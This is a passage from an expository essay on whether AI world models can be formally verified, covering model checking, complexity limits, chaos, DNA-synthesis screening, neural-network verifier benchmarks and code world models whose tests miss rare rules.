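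Symbolic model checking performs the same search, but describes sets of states instead of listing their members. Suppose a plant has a row of 300 valves, all shut at first. The controller moves one valve at a time. It may shut any valve, but may open one only if the valves next to it are shut. The specification is that two neighbouring valves are never open together. The plant can reach all of the roughly 6 × 10⁶² states that satisfy this, which is too many for any computer to list. But 299 short conditions, one for each neighbouring pair, describe the whole set. The proof is also short, because shutting a valve cannot create an open pair, and the controller opens a valve only when its neighbours are shut.

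Many symbolic model checkers store such sets as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test the variables in a fixed order and merge any parts that would continue identically. When the valves are read from left to right, only whether the previous valve was open matters at each point, so the diagram needs fewer than 600 boxes to describe 6 × 10⁶² states. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) used this technique in *Symbolic Model Checking* to verify a circuit with more than 10²⁰ states, far too many to list.

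The saving depends on how the variables are related. Suppose instead that 150 valves each have a backup in another building, and the diagram must describe all the states in which every valve agrees with its backup. If the diagram tests each valve and then its backup, 450 boxes are enough. If it tests all the valves first, it needs a separate branch for each of the 2¹⁵⁰ possible patterns before it reaches the first backup. A good ordering keeps this diagram small, but Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that for some relations no ordering does, such as the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers. This is a problem for scientific simulations, which multiply constantly. For instance, the rate of a chemical reaction usually depends on the product of two concentrations.

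Symbolic methods work well when each part of a system interacts with a few others in a regular pattern, as in much digital hardware. They can fail on far smaller systems in which every part affects every other. Computing the reachable states step by step can also be difficult, because the set reachable after 50 steps can be much more complicated than the starting set or the final invariant. Some newer tools avoid computing these intermediate sets and search directly for an invariant, which helps only if a manageable one exists.

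### When no short proof exists

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that sometimes none does. Reachability is the question whether any permitted sequence of steps leads to a given kind of state, such as an overflow. Theorists ask how the cost of answering it grows with the length of the model's description. The important case is a compact description, such as 300 switches and a page of rules, rather than a table with a row for every state. Two classes of yes/no question matter here:

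- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate. "Short" means that its length and the time needed to check it grow polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Reachability for compactly described finite systems is PSPACE-complete, meaning it belongs to PSPACE and a fast procedure can translate any other PSPACE problem into it. It is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

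Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that reachability can be decided with little memory. To find out whether state t can follow from state s within 2ᵏ steps, his algorithm tries every possible midpoint m. It checks whether m can follow from s within half as many steps, and then whether t can follow from m within the other half. Both checks can use the same memory, so the computer stores only one midpoint for each halving. With 300 switches there are 2³⁰⁰ states, so 300 halvings are enough, because any path of more than 2³⁰⁰ steps would visit some state twice and could be shortened. The 300 stored midpoints, at 300 bits each, take up 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, but the search would take far too long to run in practice.

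Reachability is as hard as any problem in PSPACE because a computer with limited memory is itself a compactly described system, with its bits as the switches and its program as the rules. The program answers "yes" exactly when the system reaches a certain state, so deciding whether that state is reachable also decides whether the program ever answers "yes".

Now suppose that every true safety claim about such systems had a short certificate. A surprising conclusion follows:

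1. The question "is every unsafe state unreachable?" would then be in NP.
2. Take any PSPACE question and swap its answers. The swapped question is still in PSPACE, so it translates into a reachability question. The original question therefore translates into a safety question.
3. Every "yes" to the original question would then have a short certificate, namely the one for the safety claim. All of PSPACE would be inside NP.
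4. NP is already inside PSPACE, because a computer can try all possible certificates one after another in the same memory. So NP would equal PSPACE.

Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but almost all complexity theorists believe that they do. If they are right, no certificate format gives every safe system a certificate that is both short and quick to check. Gödel's theorem guarantees that a proof still exists for those systems, but no AI, however capable, can find a short one. Even when the invariant has a short formula, somebody must still prove that no permitted step leads out of the set, and there may be no short proof of that.

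A time limit helps somewhat, because any failure that testers find is then easy to demonstrate. If a claim covers only the next T steps, where T is modest, like the 24 hours in the first tank example, the list of steps leading to a failure is a short certificate of that failure. Without a time limit, the list can be far longer, since a system of 300 switches that counts upwards can run for 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps before it reaches its one unsafe state. With the limit, the question "can the system fail within T steps?" is in NP, and the question "is it safe for T steps?" is in coNP, the class where every "no" has a short certificate. Both are complete for their classes, so if every true claim of safety for T steps had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists also doubt.

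Finer detail reduces this advantage. A day takes 24 steps in an hourly model but more than 10¹⁸ in a simulation that advances 20 femtoseconds at a time. If T can be that large relative to the model's description, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is with no time limit.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular hospital model is intractable. Even a huge system can have a very short proof, as the row of valves shows. But hard cases can arise in practice, because a general-purpose computer that runs arbitrary programs can produce them, and a world model for judging the actions of an advanced AI would often have to include computers.

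Questions about models with continuous quantities can be undecidable, not just slow to answer. A question is undecidable if no algorithm finishes with the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program with unlimited memory ever stops. Cristopher Moore showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can imitate any such program, with the digits of its coordinates serving as the memory. Even given the exact starting position, no algorithm can answer every question about where the particle will eventually go.

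In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) looked for the boundary between decidable and undecidable hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. They found an algorithm for systems in which each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits and restarts at a known value whenever those limits change. Slightly more general systems are undecidable, including some with only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch that can pause.

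The tank with a continuous inflow falls outside the class their algorithm handles, because the water level does not reset when the drain opens, but we still proved it safe in a few lines. Undecidability means that no single method works for every system, though a particular system may still have an easy proof. The constructions used to prove undecidability also depend on storing unlimited information in exact values, which a little random disturbance would destroy. A model that includes such disturbance may be easier to verify than an idealised one.

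### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially. If an error of one millionth doubles at every step, it exceeds one after 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. Better instruments help little, because predicting 40 steps ahead instead of 20 would require measuring the starting state about a million times more accurately.

A simple example is a number x between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step, with any whole-number part discarded. If x starts at 0.3, it becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If we know the starting value only to within one millionth, after 20 steps x could be almost anywhere in its range. A verifier's set of possible values would then cover the whole range, so the verifier could not prove any claim about the exact value of x.

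Other claims about the same system are easy to prove. The value x always stays between 0 and 1, since the rule discards anything larger. Some statistical claims can also be proved if the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The values that land in an interval of length L come from two intervals of length L/2, so x is still equally likely to be anywhere after one step, and by induction after any number of steps. Nobody could say whether x will be above 0.99 at step 1,000, but the probability that it will be is exactly 1 per cent.

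Edward Lorenz's 1963 weather equations are the classic example of chaos, yet a barrier function shows that their solutions never leave a certain bounded region. Chaos rules out a proof that depends on following one future in detail, but many safety claims only set limits on a quantity or a frequency. For a realistic climate model, scientists usually estimate the frequencies from many runs because nobody has proved them.

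Feedback can remove the problem. Suppose a deviation doubles at each step, but a controller measures it to within one millionth and subtracts twice the measured value. The next deviation is then at most two millionths, and so is every later one. This one-line proof holds for any number of steps, even though the system would be unpredictable after 20 steps without the controller.

When a system is chaotic, a result proved about its equations can be false of the program that simulates them. An ordinary computer stores x with 53 binary digits, and each doubling shifts one of them out. From any starting value above one hundredth, the program reaches exactly zero in fewer than 60 steps and stays there. The 1 per cent claim is therefore false of the simulation, even though it is true of the equation. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly warns in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about neural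 networks can be irrelevant to the network that actually runs if they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that chaos makes an adequate world model impossible, and reply in part that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is 97.6 per cent over a day but less than 0.02 per cent over a year. The guarantee remains valid, but it soon becomes useless unless the model is extremely reliable.

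They also argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, so the world must be predictable enough for such an AI to model. This is only partly convincing, because an AI that keeps measuring and correcting, like the controller above, needs to predict only a short way ahead, whereas a proof in advance has to cover every possible course of events. A model good enough for planning may also be far too complicated to prove anything about.

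### The DNA synthesiser

One of the best-known examples in this debate involves all four obstacles. Tegmark and Omohundro take a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They propose proof requirements that would stop the attack at every stage. AI design tools would release only designs provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

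Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, replies that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says that about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is still unknown, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

On the broad reading, he is right about more than the missing biology. Proving that no product of the machine can harm anyone would require a model of the human body, which has about 30 trillion cells. Simulating even the simplest bacterium for 105 minutes takes days. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible DNA sequences of 200 letters. An infection can depend on chance events in a few cells, so a useful claim could at best limit the probability of harm. The rules are also incomplete, even for the stripped-down bacterium, because 91 of its 493 genes had no known function when Stevens and colleagues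 built their model.

But someone can prove a much narrower property. Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early targets that need no complex world model. Suppose H is a list of dangerous sequences, each k letters long. The claim is that if the machine makes an order x, then no stretch of k letters in x is on the list:

makes(x) ⇒ for every position i, the k letters of x that start at i are not in H.

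For an order of 3,000 letters and a k of 50, the control program compares 2,951 stretches with the list and refuses the order if any of them matches. The proof uses the invariant "no stretch compared so far is on the list". It covers orders of every length, and it requires no knowledge of biology because the claim being proved is about the software's inputs and outputs.

MIT Media Lab's *Taming information hazards in synthetic biology research* explains that companies don't want to reveal the DNA sequences they order, and that a list of hazardous sequences must be useless to anyone who steals it. One suggested solution is to compare hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from the sequences. But changing a single letter changes the hash completely, so the list needs a separate entry for every variant it is meant to catch. Covering a 50-letter sequence with up to two substitutions takes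 11,176 entries. Cryptographers can prove many properties of such a scheme, but they can't prove that the list contains the right sequences.

Tegmark and Omohundro's framework offers an even simpler property to prove, which is that the machine makes only sequences an authorised body has approved. Secure hardware could enforce this by checking for a cryptographic signature before it acts. The proof would not establish which sequences are dangerous, so the experts who sign them would have to decide that by ordinary scientific judgement.

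Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore defeats the original promise but not the screening claim. Dalrymple and colleagues blur the distinction, because their paper also describes an AI that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. That version requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease, and a proof about list-matching software does not help build one. A verified screener could still prevent a lot of harm, since making a known pathogen is probably easier than inventing a new one.

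### Designing systems for verification

Omohundro's general answer to complexity objections is that engineers should formally model their systems and design them so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot violate the safety criteria. They do not need to verify arbitrary systems. This is a good answer to the worst-case theorems, because an engineer who cannot verify one controller can build another, just as the designer of the valve plant can choose a rule that makes the proof trivial. The designer of a program whose search might run forever can add a time limit and a safe default, and then prove that the program responds in time without predicting how the search will go.

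AI already makes this kind of design easier in software. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI could write code together with a proof of correctness for 82 per cent of test problems in Dafny, a language built for automated verification, compared with 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The comparison is rough because the problems were not the same for all three languages, but it fits the idea that systems designed for verification are easier to verify.

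Good design also lets engineers divide a proof into parts. If each component has a precise interface, they can prove that it behaves correctly as long as its neighbours do. The work then grows with the number of components instead of the number of combined states. Dalrymple and colleagues want to build whole systems this way, from sensors and processors upwards.

Nature has no such interfaces. According to Yates, one of the last big hurdles in the cell simulation was working out how the membrane and the DNA affect each other while both are moving. Even manufactured parts interact in ways their designers did not intend. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, rapidly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in the next row.

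Even when engineers don't design the environment, they can reduce how much a proof must assume about it. The tank proof assumes only that no more than 10 litres a minute flow in, and a narrow inlet pipe could enforce that limit. Similarly, a designer can prove that a drug pump never delivers more than a set dose, whatever happens to the patient. Where engineers can't physically enforce a limit, they can still assume less by using a deliberately cautious model of the surroundings.

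This works much better when safety depends on what the machine avoids doing than on what it achieves. Proving that the pump never exceeds its limit does not prove that the patient will recover, and too small a dose can also kill. Similarly, engineers can prove that no power line overheats if they design the grid to disconnect customers whenever a line approaches its limit. But a blackout in a heatwave is one of the harms the grid is supposed to prevent. A proof that the power stays on has to account for the weather, the demand for electricity and the behaviour of millions of customers, none of which were designed to be easy to verify.

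## Can a neural world model be verified directly?

Engineers do not design the inner workings of a learned world model, so they cannot choose a structure that makes the proof easy. But a neural network is still a mathematical function, built from additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, and some programs can prove claims about such functions. These programs work well when a claim concerns one pass through the network and a narrow range of inputs. A rollout, however, takes many passes, and a safety specification usually has to cover a wide range of situations.

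### Splitting cases and bounding outputs

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Each unit is therefore either "on" or "off". Once we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to check.

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many litres a pump will move in the next minute. Its input x is the number of litres by which a tank is above its target level, and lies between −1 and 1. The network has two units and adds their outputs:

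h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method carries upper and lower bounds through the network one layer at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the claim, because it does not account for the two units never being on together.

One remedy is to split the problem into two cases and prove the claim in each. If x is at least 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

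Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line in x instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so no split is necessary.

The leading verifiers combine linear bounds with case splitting. In a deep network, each linear bound is slightly loose, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose to prove the claim, the verifier picks a unit that could still be on or off, treats the two cases separately and computes tighter bounds for each. Meanwhile, it searches for an input that violates the claim. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, though good bounds usually settle most of them early.

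The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in one given range that produces an output in another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, describes a benchmark from the annual contest for verifiers that shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. For the condition "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails, so one unit can check one condition. Further units reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding an input that gives the right output then means solving the puzzle, which is a standard NP-complete problem. So, as with the time-limited claims in the last section, some true safety claims about networks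 have no short proof unless NP equals coNP.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The contest gives every tool a network, a claim and a time limit, on rented computers of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, on 30 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks for the previous year. The table shows some of the 2026 results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Where the time limit varies between claims, or the organisers give only a total, the table shows the average.

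| Network | Parameters | Claim | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned quadrotor model with controller | 275 | The controller steadies the aircraft | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | No step leaves the safe set | 90 s | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is right in specified encounters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
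| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted grid settings break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes do not alter the label | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 18 |

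Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, as many as the 300-switch system in the last section. The first attempts took up to several days per claim, and some never finished. The winner now settles many of the claims in about two seconds. Splitting accounts for much of the improvement, since a deliberately simple entry that computed bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 true claims.

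AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the main track, with 97 per cent of the winner's score.

These results are less trustworthy than a proof in Lean, because the contest does not require tools to produce a proof certificate. Trusting a "proved" result therefore means trusting a large program. The organisers test for errors with claims whose answers they already know, including some with well-hidden violations, and even the winner gave one wrong answer. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer claims, compared with the winner's 123. But ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the vision-transformer benchmark excludes most claims with known violations, so a false "proved" would be hard to notice. The organisers aim to require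 certificates in the long term.

The rounding problem that Hatfield-Dodds raised affects these results too. Ladner and colleagues note that the answer can depend on the software that runs the network when outputs are very close to a limit.

### Are the weights too large to reason about?

The world models whose sizes are public are much larger than most of these networks. Google DeepMind's Genie, a 2024 model that generates playable video scenes, has 11 billion parameters. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model trained on video and used for robot planning, has about 1.2 billion. Their size makes it seem impossible to prove anything about them.

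A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGGNet has about a ninth as many parameters as V-JEPA 2, and the winner proved every claim about it. Simple interval bounds take roughly as much computation as running the network twice, so the computation grows in proportion to the network's size. The exponential growth comes from the undecided units. If the claim covers only slight changes to one image, most units stay on or stay off throughout, and the network is nearly linear.

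One benchmark tests this by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more undecided units. The two best tools still solved all 120 of its claims, but several others did much worse. Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet, yet the winning tool left 77 of their 200 claims unresolved. Transformers multiply computed quantities by one another, and linear bounds on these products are loose. V-JEPA 2 is also a transformer, with about 16,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers tested.

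Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The contest includes image classifiers trained so that verifiers can prove that small pixel changes won't alter their answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one such network classifies 83.5 per cent of pictures correctly if the permitted change is 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The same design classifies 57.2 per cent correctly if the permitted change is 8 steps. Ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. A world model trained this way might be provably stable but too inaccurate to be useful.

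The claims are also very narrow. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the proof covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a safety case for a robot would have to cover the whole room. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), most work in the field concerned small changes to images, and the contest still tends to focus on them.

### From one prediction to a rollout

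A world model's output becomes its next input, so the bounds from one step are the starting range for the next. Suppose each variable starts with a range of width 0.01, and each step makes the range 1.5 times wider. After n steps the width is 0.01 × 1.5ⁿ. If the variables run from 0 to 1, the bounds are useless after 12 steps, because their width is about 1.3.

A verifier's bounds can grow even if the real uncertainty doesn't. For example, a pendulum's state can be described by two numbers, its position and its suitably scaled velocity, and each step of a model might rotate that state by 45 degrees around the origin. A square of possible states with sides of 0.01 then becomes a diamond of the same size. But a verifier that keeps only an upper and a lower bound for each number has to enclose the diamond in a new upright square, with sides √2 times longer. After 20 steps, its square is 1,024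 times wider than at the start, or about 10 units across, while the true set has made two and a half turns and is still 0.01 wide. All of this growth comes from describing the set with upright squares, unlike in a chaotic system, where the real uncertainty grows too.

Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces helps only a little. If ranges grow 1.5-fold per step, halving every starting range gains fewer than two steps. To keep the width at 1 or less after 20 steps, the verifier would need to split each variable's range into 34 pieces. For a state of six numbers, it would have to solve 34⁶, or about 1.5 billion, separate problems, and the internal state of a video model has thousands of numbers.

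More precise descriptions of the set, such as the straight lines used above, avoid much of the loss. A verifier that records how the two numbers vary together can rotate the square exactly. An engineer can also verify 20 copies of the network joined into one deep network. But if each step leaves 50 units undecided, the joined network has 1,000.

Invariants are a better solution because the verifier has to check only one step. In the safety-certificate benchmark in the table, the networks combine a learned safe set, a controller and the system's dynamics, and the verifier checks that no permitted state in the set leads outside it. The quadrotor benchmark is even closer to a world model because it includes a small network that has learned how the aircraft moves. The verifier tries to prove claims about a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the aircraft is steady. Only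 two of the 13 tools proved any of these claims, but those two settled all 80.

Researchers have verified a neural world model directly, but it had only 275 parameters and a state of six numbers. V-JEPA 2 has over four million times as many parameters. Verifying a larger model requires finding a suitable invariant, then showing that the set of states after a step fits inside the set before it. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the usual ways of describing sets suit networks with a small, fixed number of layers. None combined fast calculation, precision and a quick test of whether one set fits inside another, so the paper introduces one that does.

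### Learned states, images and random numbers

The quadrotor's six numbers have agreed physical meanings, but the internal state of a large world model is usually a list of perhaps thousands of unlabelled numbers. A specification such as "the robot stays a metre away from people" therefore can't be written directly in terms of that state. Engineers can train a second, smaller network to estimate the distance from the internal state, but the proof then applies to the estimate rather than the actual distance. If the estimator fails to detect a person in an unusual posture, the proof still succeeds.

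Images cause a similar problem at the input, because no formula describes "every picture this camera could take of an empty road". One workaround is to have another network generate the pictures. In one benchmark, a generator produces a road scene from five numbers: the distance to a car ahead and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, and the winning verifier settled 20 of 21 claims on networks with up to 68 million parameters. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the given ranges, but it doesn't cover things on real roads that the generator never produces.

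Many world models also draw random numbers at each step, so one situation can lead to several plausible futures. A verifier can treat these numbers as extra inputs and cover every value in some range. The numbers usually come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which has no limits, so the range must leave some values out. Suppose the range stops at four standard deviations and the model draws 1,000 numbers a step. Each draw falls outside the range with a probability of about 6 in 100,000. Over 20 steps, at least one of the 20,000 draws falls outside it in about 72 per cent of rollouts, and the proof does not apply to those. Stopping at six standard deviations reduces this to about 4 in 100,000 rollouts, but the wider range loosens the bounds. It also makes the verifier cover cases in which thousands of draws are extreme at once, which practically never happens. A supermartingale avoids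 this by using the average over the draws, but this requires proving a bound on that average for a large network.

### Guarantees about predictions

Even if a verifier proved that a large network never predicts a collision, the network's predictions might still be inaccurate. Researchers are trying several ways to bound the difference between a learned model and the system it describes.

Ghosh (2026) argues in *Reduced-Order Models* that engineers had such bounds for simpler models long before the current interest in world models. His main example is the cooling of a data centre. Engineers measured air temperatures at about a hundred points and extracted a few patterns that together reproduced most of the variation. Their model predicted how strongly each pattern would appear under different settings of the cooling units. A formula bounded the error of each prediction before it was used,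 so the controller could reject predictions that were not accurate enough. The engineers tested the complete system in a real facility.

Ghosh believes that learned world models are kept out of power grids and chemical plants more by the lack of such bounds than by a lack of accuracy. He also acknowledges why the older models fell out of favour. They could combine their patterns only by adding them, and their bounds held for only seconds. Some constants in the bounds were measured at one site and did not transfer to another. This last weakness matters most here because a bound that depends on a measured constant is only as reliable as the measurement.

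For learned models, researchers use a similar quantity called the abstraction error, which measures how much a simplified model's transitions differ from the real ones. Suppose that from every state, the model's probability for any group of next states is within ε of the true probability. The model's probability for any event over n steps is then within nε of the true probability. If a verifier proves that the model's risk of collision over 20 steps is at most 0.1 per cent, and ε is 0.0005, the real risk is at most 1.1 per cent.

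The condition "from every state" is hard to meet. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current methods of estimating the error are overcautious and often assume a fixed stream of data or a fully explored environment. He imagines a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. If the shortcut made up one in 10,000 training steps, a model that was always wrong about it could still have an average error of only 0.0001. That average would no longer reflect the model's error once the robot started using the shortcut every day.

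Delgrange proposes that agents keep re-estimating the error for each part of the environment while they learn. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it, and would reject behaviour changes that relied on it. The proposal is sensible, but it is a research agenda with no experiments of its own. The error estimates would come from samples, so the guarantee would be statistical.

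A more indirect method infers what an agent predicts from the choices it makes. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider an action that leads to some result with probability P. They offer the agent two goals, to obtain the result exactly r times in n attempts or exactly r + 1 times. A good agent picks whichever is likelier, and the value of r at which it switches reveals its implied estimate of P. If the agent's success rate on such goals is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

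1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

This is 0.01 with 49 attempts and a perfect agent, and can be as large as 0.044 if δ is 0.1. The result is useful because it applies to single steps, so it can certify the few that a plan depends on even if the agent has not learned the others. But it assumes a finite number of states, and the procedure needs the true value of P to issue a certificate. It can therefore test whether an agent has learned something we already know, but it cannot supply facts we don't have about a hospital or a grid.

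### Guarantees about the representation

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study when a model's learned state recovers the variables that govern a scene, such as the angles of a robot's joints. LeJEPA trains a network to give related observations, such as nearby video frames, similar internal states, and to make the internal states as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian requirement stops the network from giving every observation the same state.

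Their theorem assumes that the true variables z are independent and Gaussian, and that each changes a little at random between observations:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. The encoder, the network that turns pictures into internal states, must produce as many numbers as there are true variables. If it meets both aims perfectly, its output is then the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, however complicated the pictures are.

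The proof splits each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between one observation and the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic part has correlation 0.81 and the cubic part 0.729. Any curved distortion therefore makes the outputs for related observations less similar, so the best encoder has none. Klindt and colleagues also prove that small failures in training cause limited errors, and that within a broader class of worlds only Gaussian variables give this guarantee. They checked the proofs in Lean, except for some standard background results they assumed.

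The remaining rotation matters for safety because a requirement such as "the first joint stays below 30 degrees" depends on it. With two joints, the first internal number could be proportional to the sum of the two angles and the second to their difference. Klindt and colleagues show that planning works equally well in the rotated variables if the planner has the true dynamics and the costs do not depend on the rotation. An engineer could find the rotation from a few labelled examples, which is far easier than interpreting an arbitrary network. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove this step by recovering each variable separately, up to order and sign. It argues that no criterion based only on the distribution of the internal states can separate the variables in this way.

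Neither kind of recovery guarantees that the model will correctly predict the effect of any action. Klindt and colleagues state that the model must still learn how actions change the state. A model could represent both joint angles perfectly and still be quite wrong about how the motor will affect them.

Their robot-arm experiment also shows how much depends on the data. They trained encoders on pictures of a simulated two-joint arm and measured how well a linear formula could translate between the internal state and the true angles, with 1 as a perfect score. The score reached 0.95 when the joint angles were drawn at random from the Gaussian distribution the theorem requires. The overall score never exceeded 0.5 when the pictures came from 10,000 runs in which a trained agent moved the arm towards goals. Those runs broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which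 one mattered most.

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through near-random exploration. That is easy in a simulator, but Ghosh observes that a careful operator refuses to put a physical plant into its most informative states, such as faults and overloads. Data from a working grid or hospital will probably look more like the goal-directed runs.

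## Can a learned model be written in a form that a proof checker accepts?

A neural world model is hard to verify partly because nobody wrote its rules down. An AI can instead explore an environment, write the rules it finds as a program, and test the program against its observations. A proof checker can then check proofs about those rules, as it does for ordinary software. This avoids most of the difficulty of reasoning about weights and unlabelled states. But the program can pass its tests even if a rule is wrong or missing, and the proof checker will not detect the error.

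Researchers call such programs code world models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes early work by Dainese and colleagues, in which a language model edited a program and a search procedure kept the versions that best explained recorded behaviour. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that once the program is written, running it needs no further predictions from a network, so people can inspect it, replay it exactly and verify it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes code world models as narrower than video models, which can continue almost any scene, because a program covers only what somebody wrote into it.

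### Programs that run but describe the wrong world

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal models. For nine simple games, the team had written reference models. Of the 135 generated models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, for example that the probabilities of all outcomes added up to one, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly over the first three moves.

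Some mismatches may be harmless, since the comparison can penalise a model for splitting one state into two. But the main error was adding structure that the reference lacked. Newer language models did not clearly do better. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference in one of 27 attempts, and the much older Llama 3.3 matched it in nine.

Open-ended situations often have no reference to compare a model against. In one scenario, a robot arranges the seating for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member says privately that the venue prefers to separate them. Two language models wrote models of this situation with visibly different structures. The description doesn't settle which is better, and a proof assistant would accept a valid proof about either.

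### A rule that random tests missed

Even for a game with definite rules, a program can pass every test and still be wrong in cases that matter. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write the rules of a small chess-like game in Python. A program passed if it reproduced every move in about 40 randomly played games. A planner then used the program to choose moves against an opponent that knew the true rules.

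The written description left out one rule. If a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5 per cent of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. If each random game triggers a rule with probability r, the probability that N games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

For this rule and 40 games, that is about 36 per cent. In 20 attempts, nine programs passed the test, and in all nine the rule had decided none of the sample games. Those nine programs won 34.5 per cent of their games, counting draws as half, compared with 49.9 per cent for a planner with the true rules. They may have had other small faults, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written version that lacked only this rule. It scored 40.4 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for its fair baseline.

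About 180 random games would reduce the chance of missing this rule to below 1 per cent. The problem arises only with a rule that skilled play triggers much more often than random play, and Aguilar Martín had to construct one. None of the rules he tried in Connect Four was both rare and decisive. But an AI that plans well is likely to find such rules, because it searches for unusual states that serve its goal.

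It helps to test the model in situations the planner will reach. In another purpose-built game, a faulty program made no errors in 2,000 random games but lost every real game. Replacing one random game with one played by a competent reference player exposed the fault. That player must already have the true rules, which is easy to arrange for a game but hard for a hospital.

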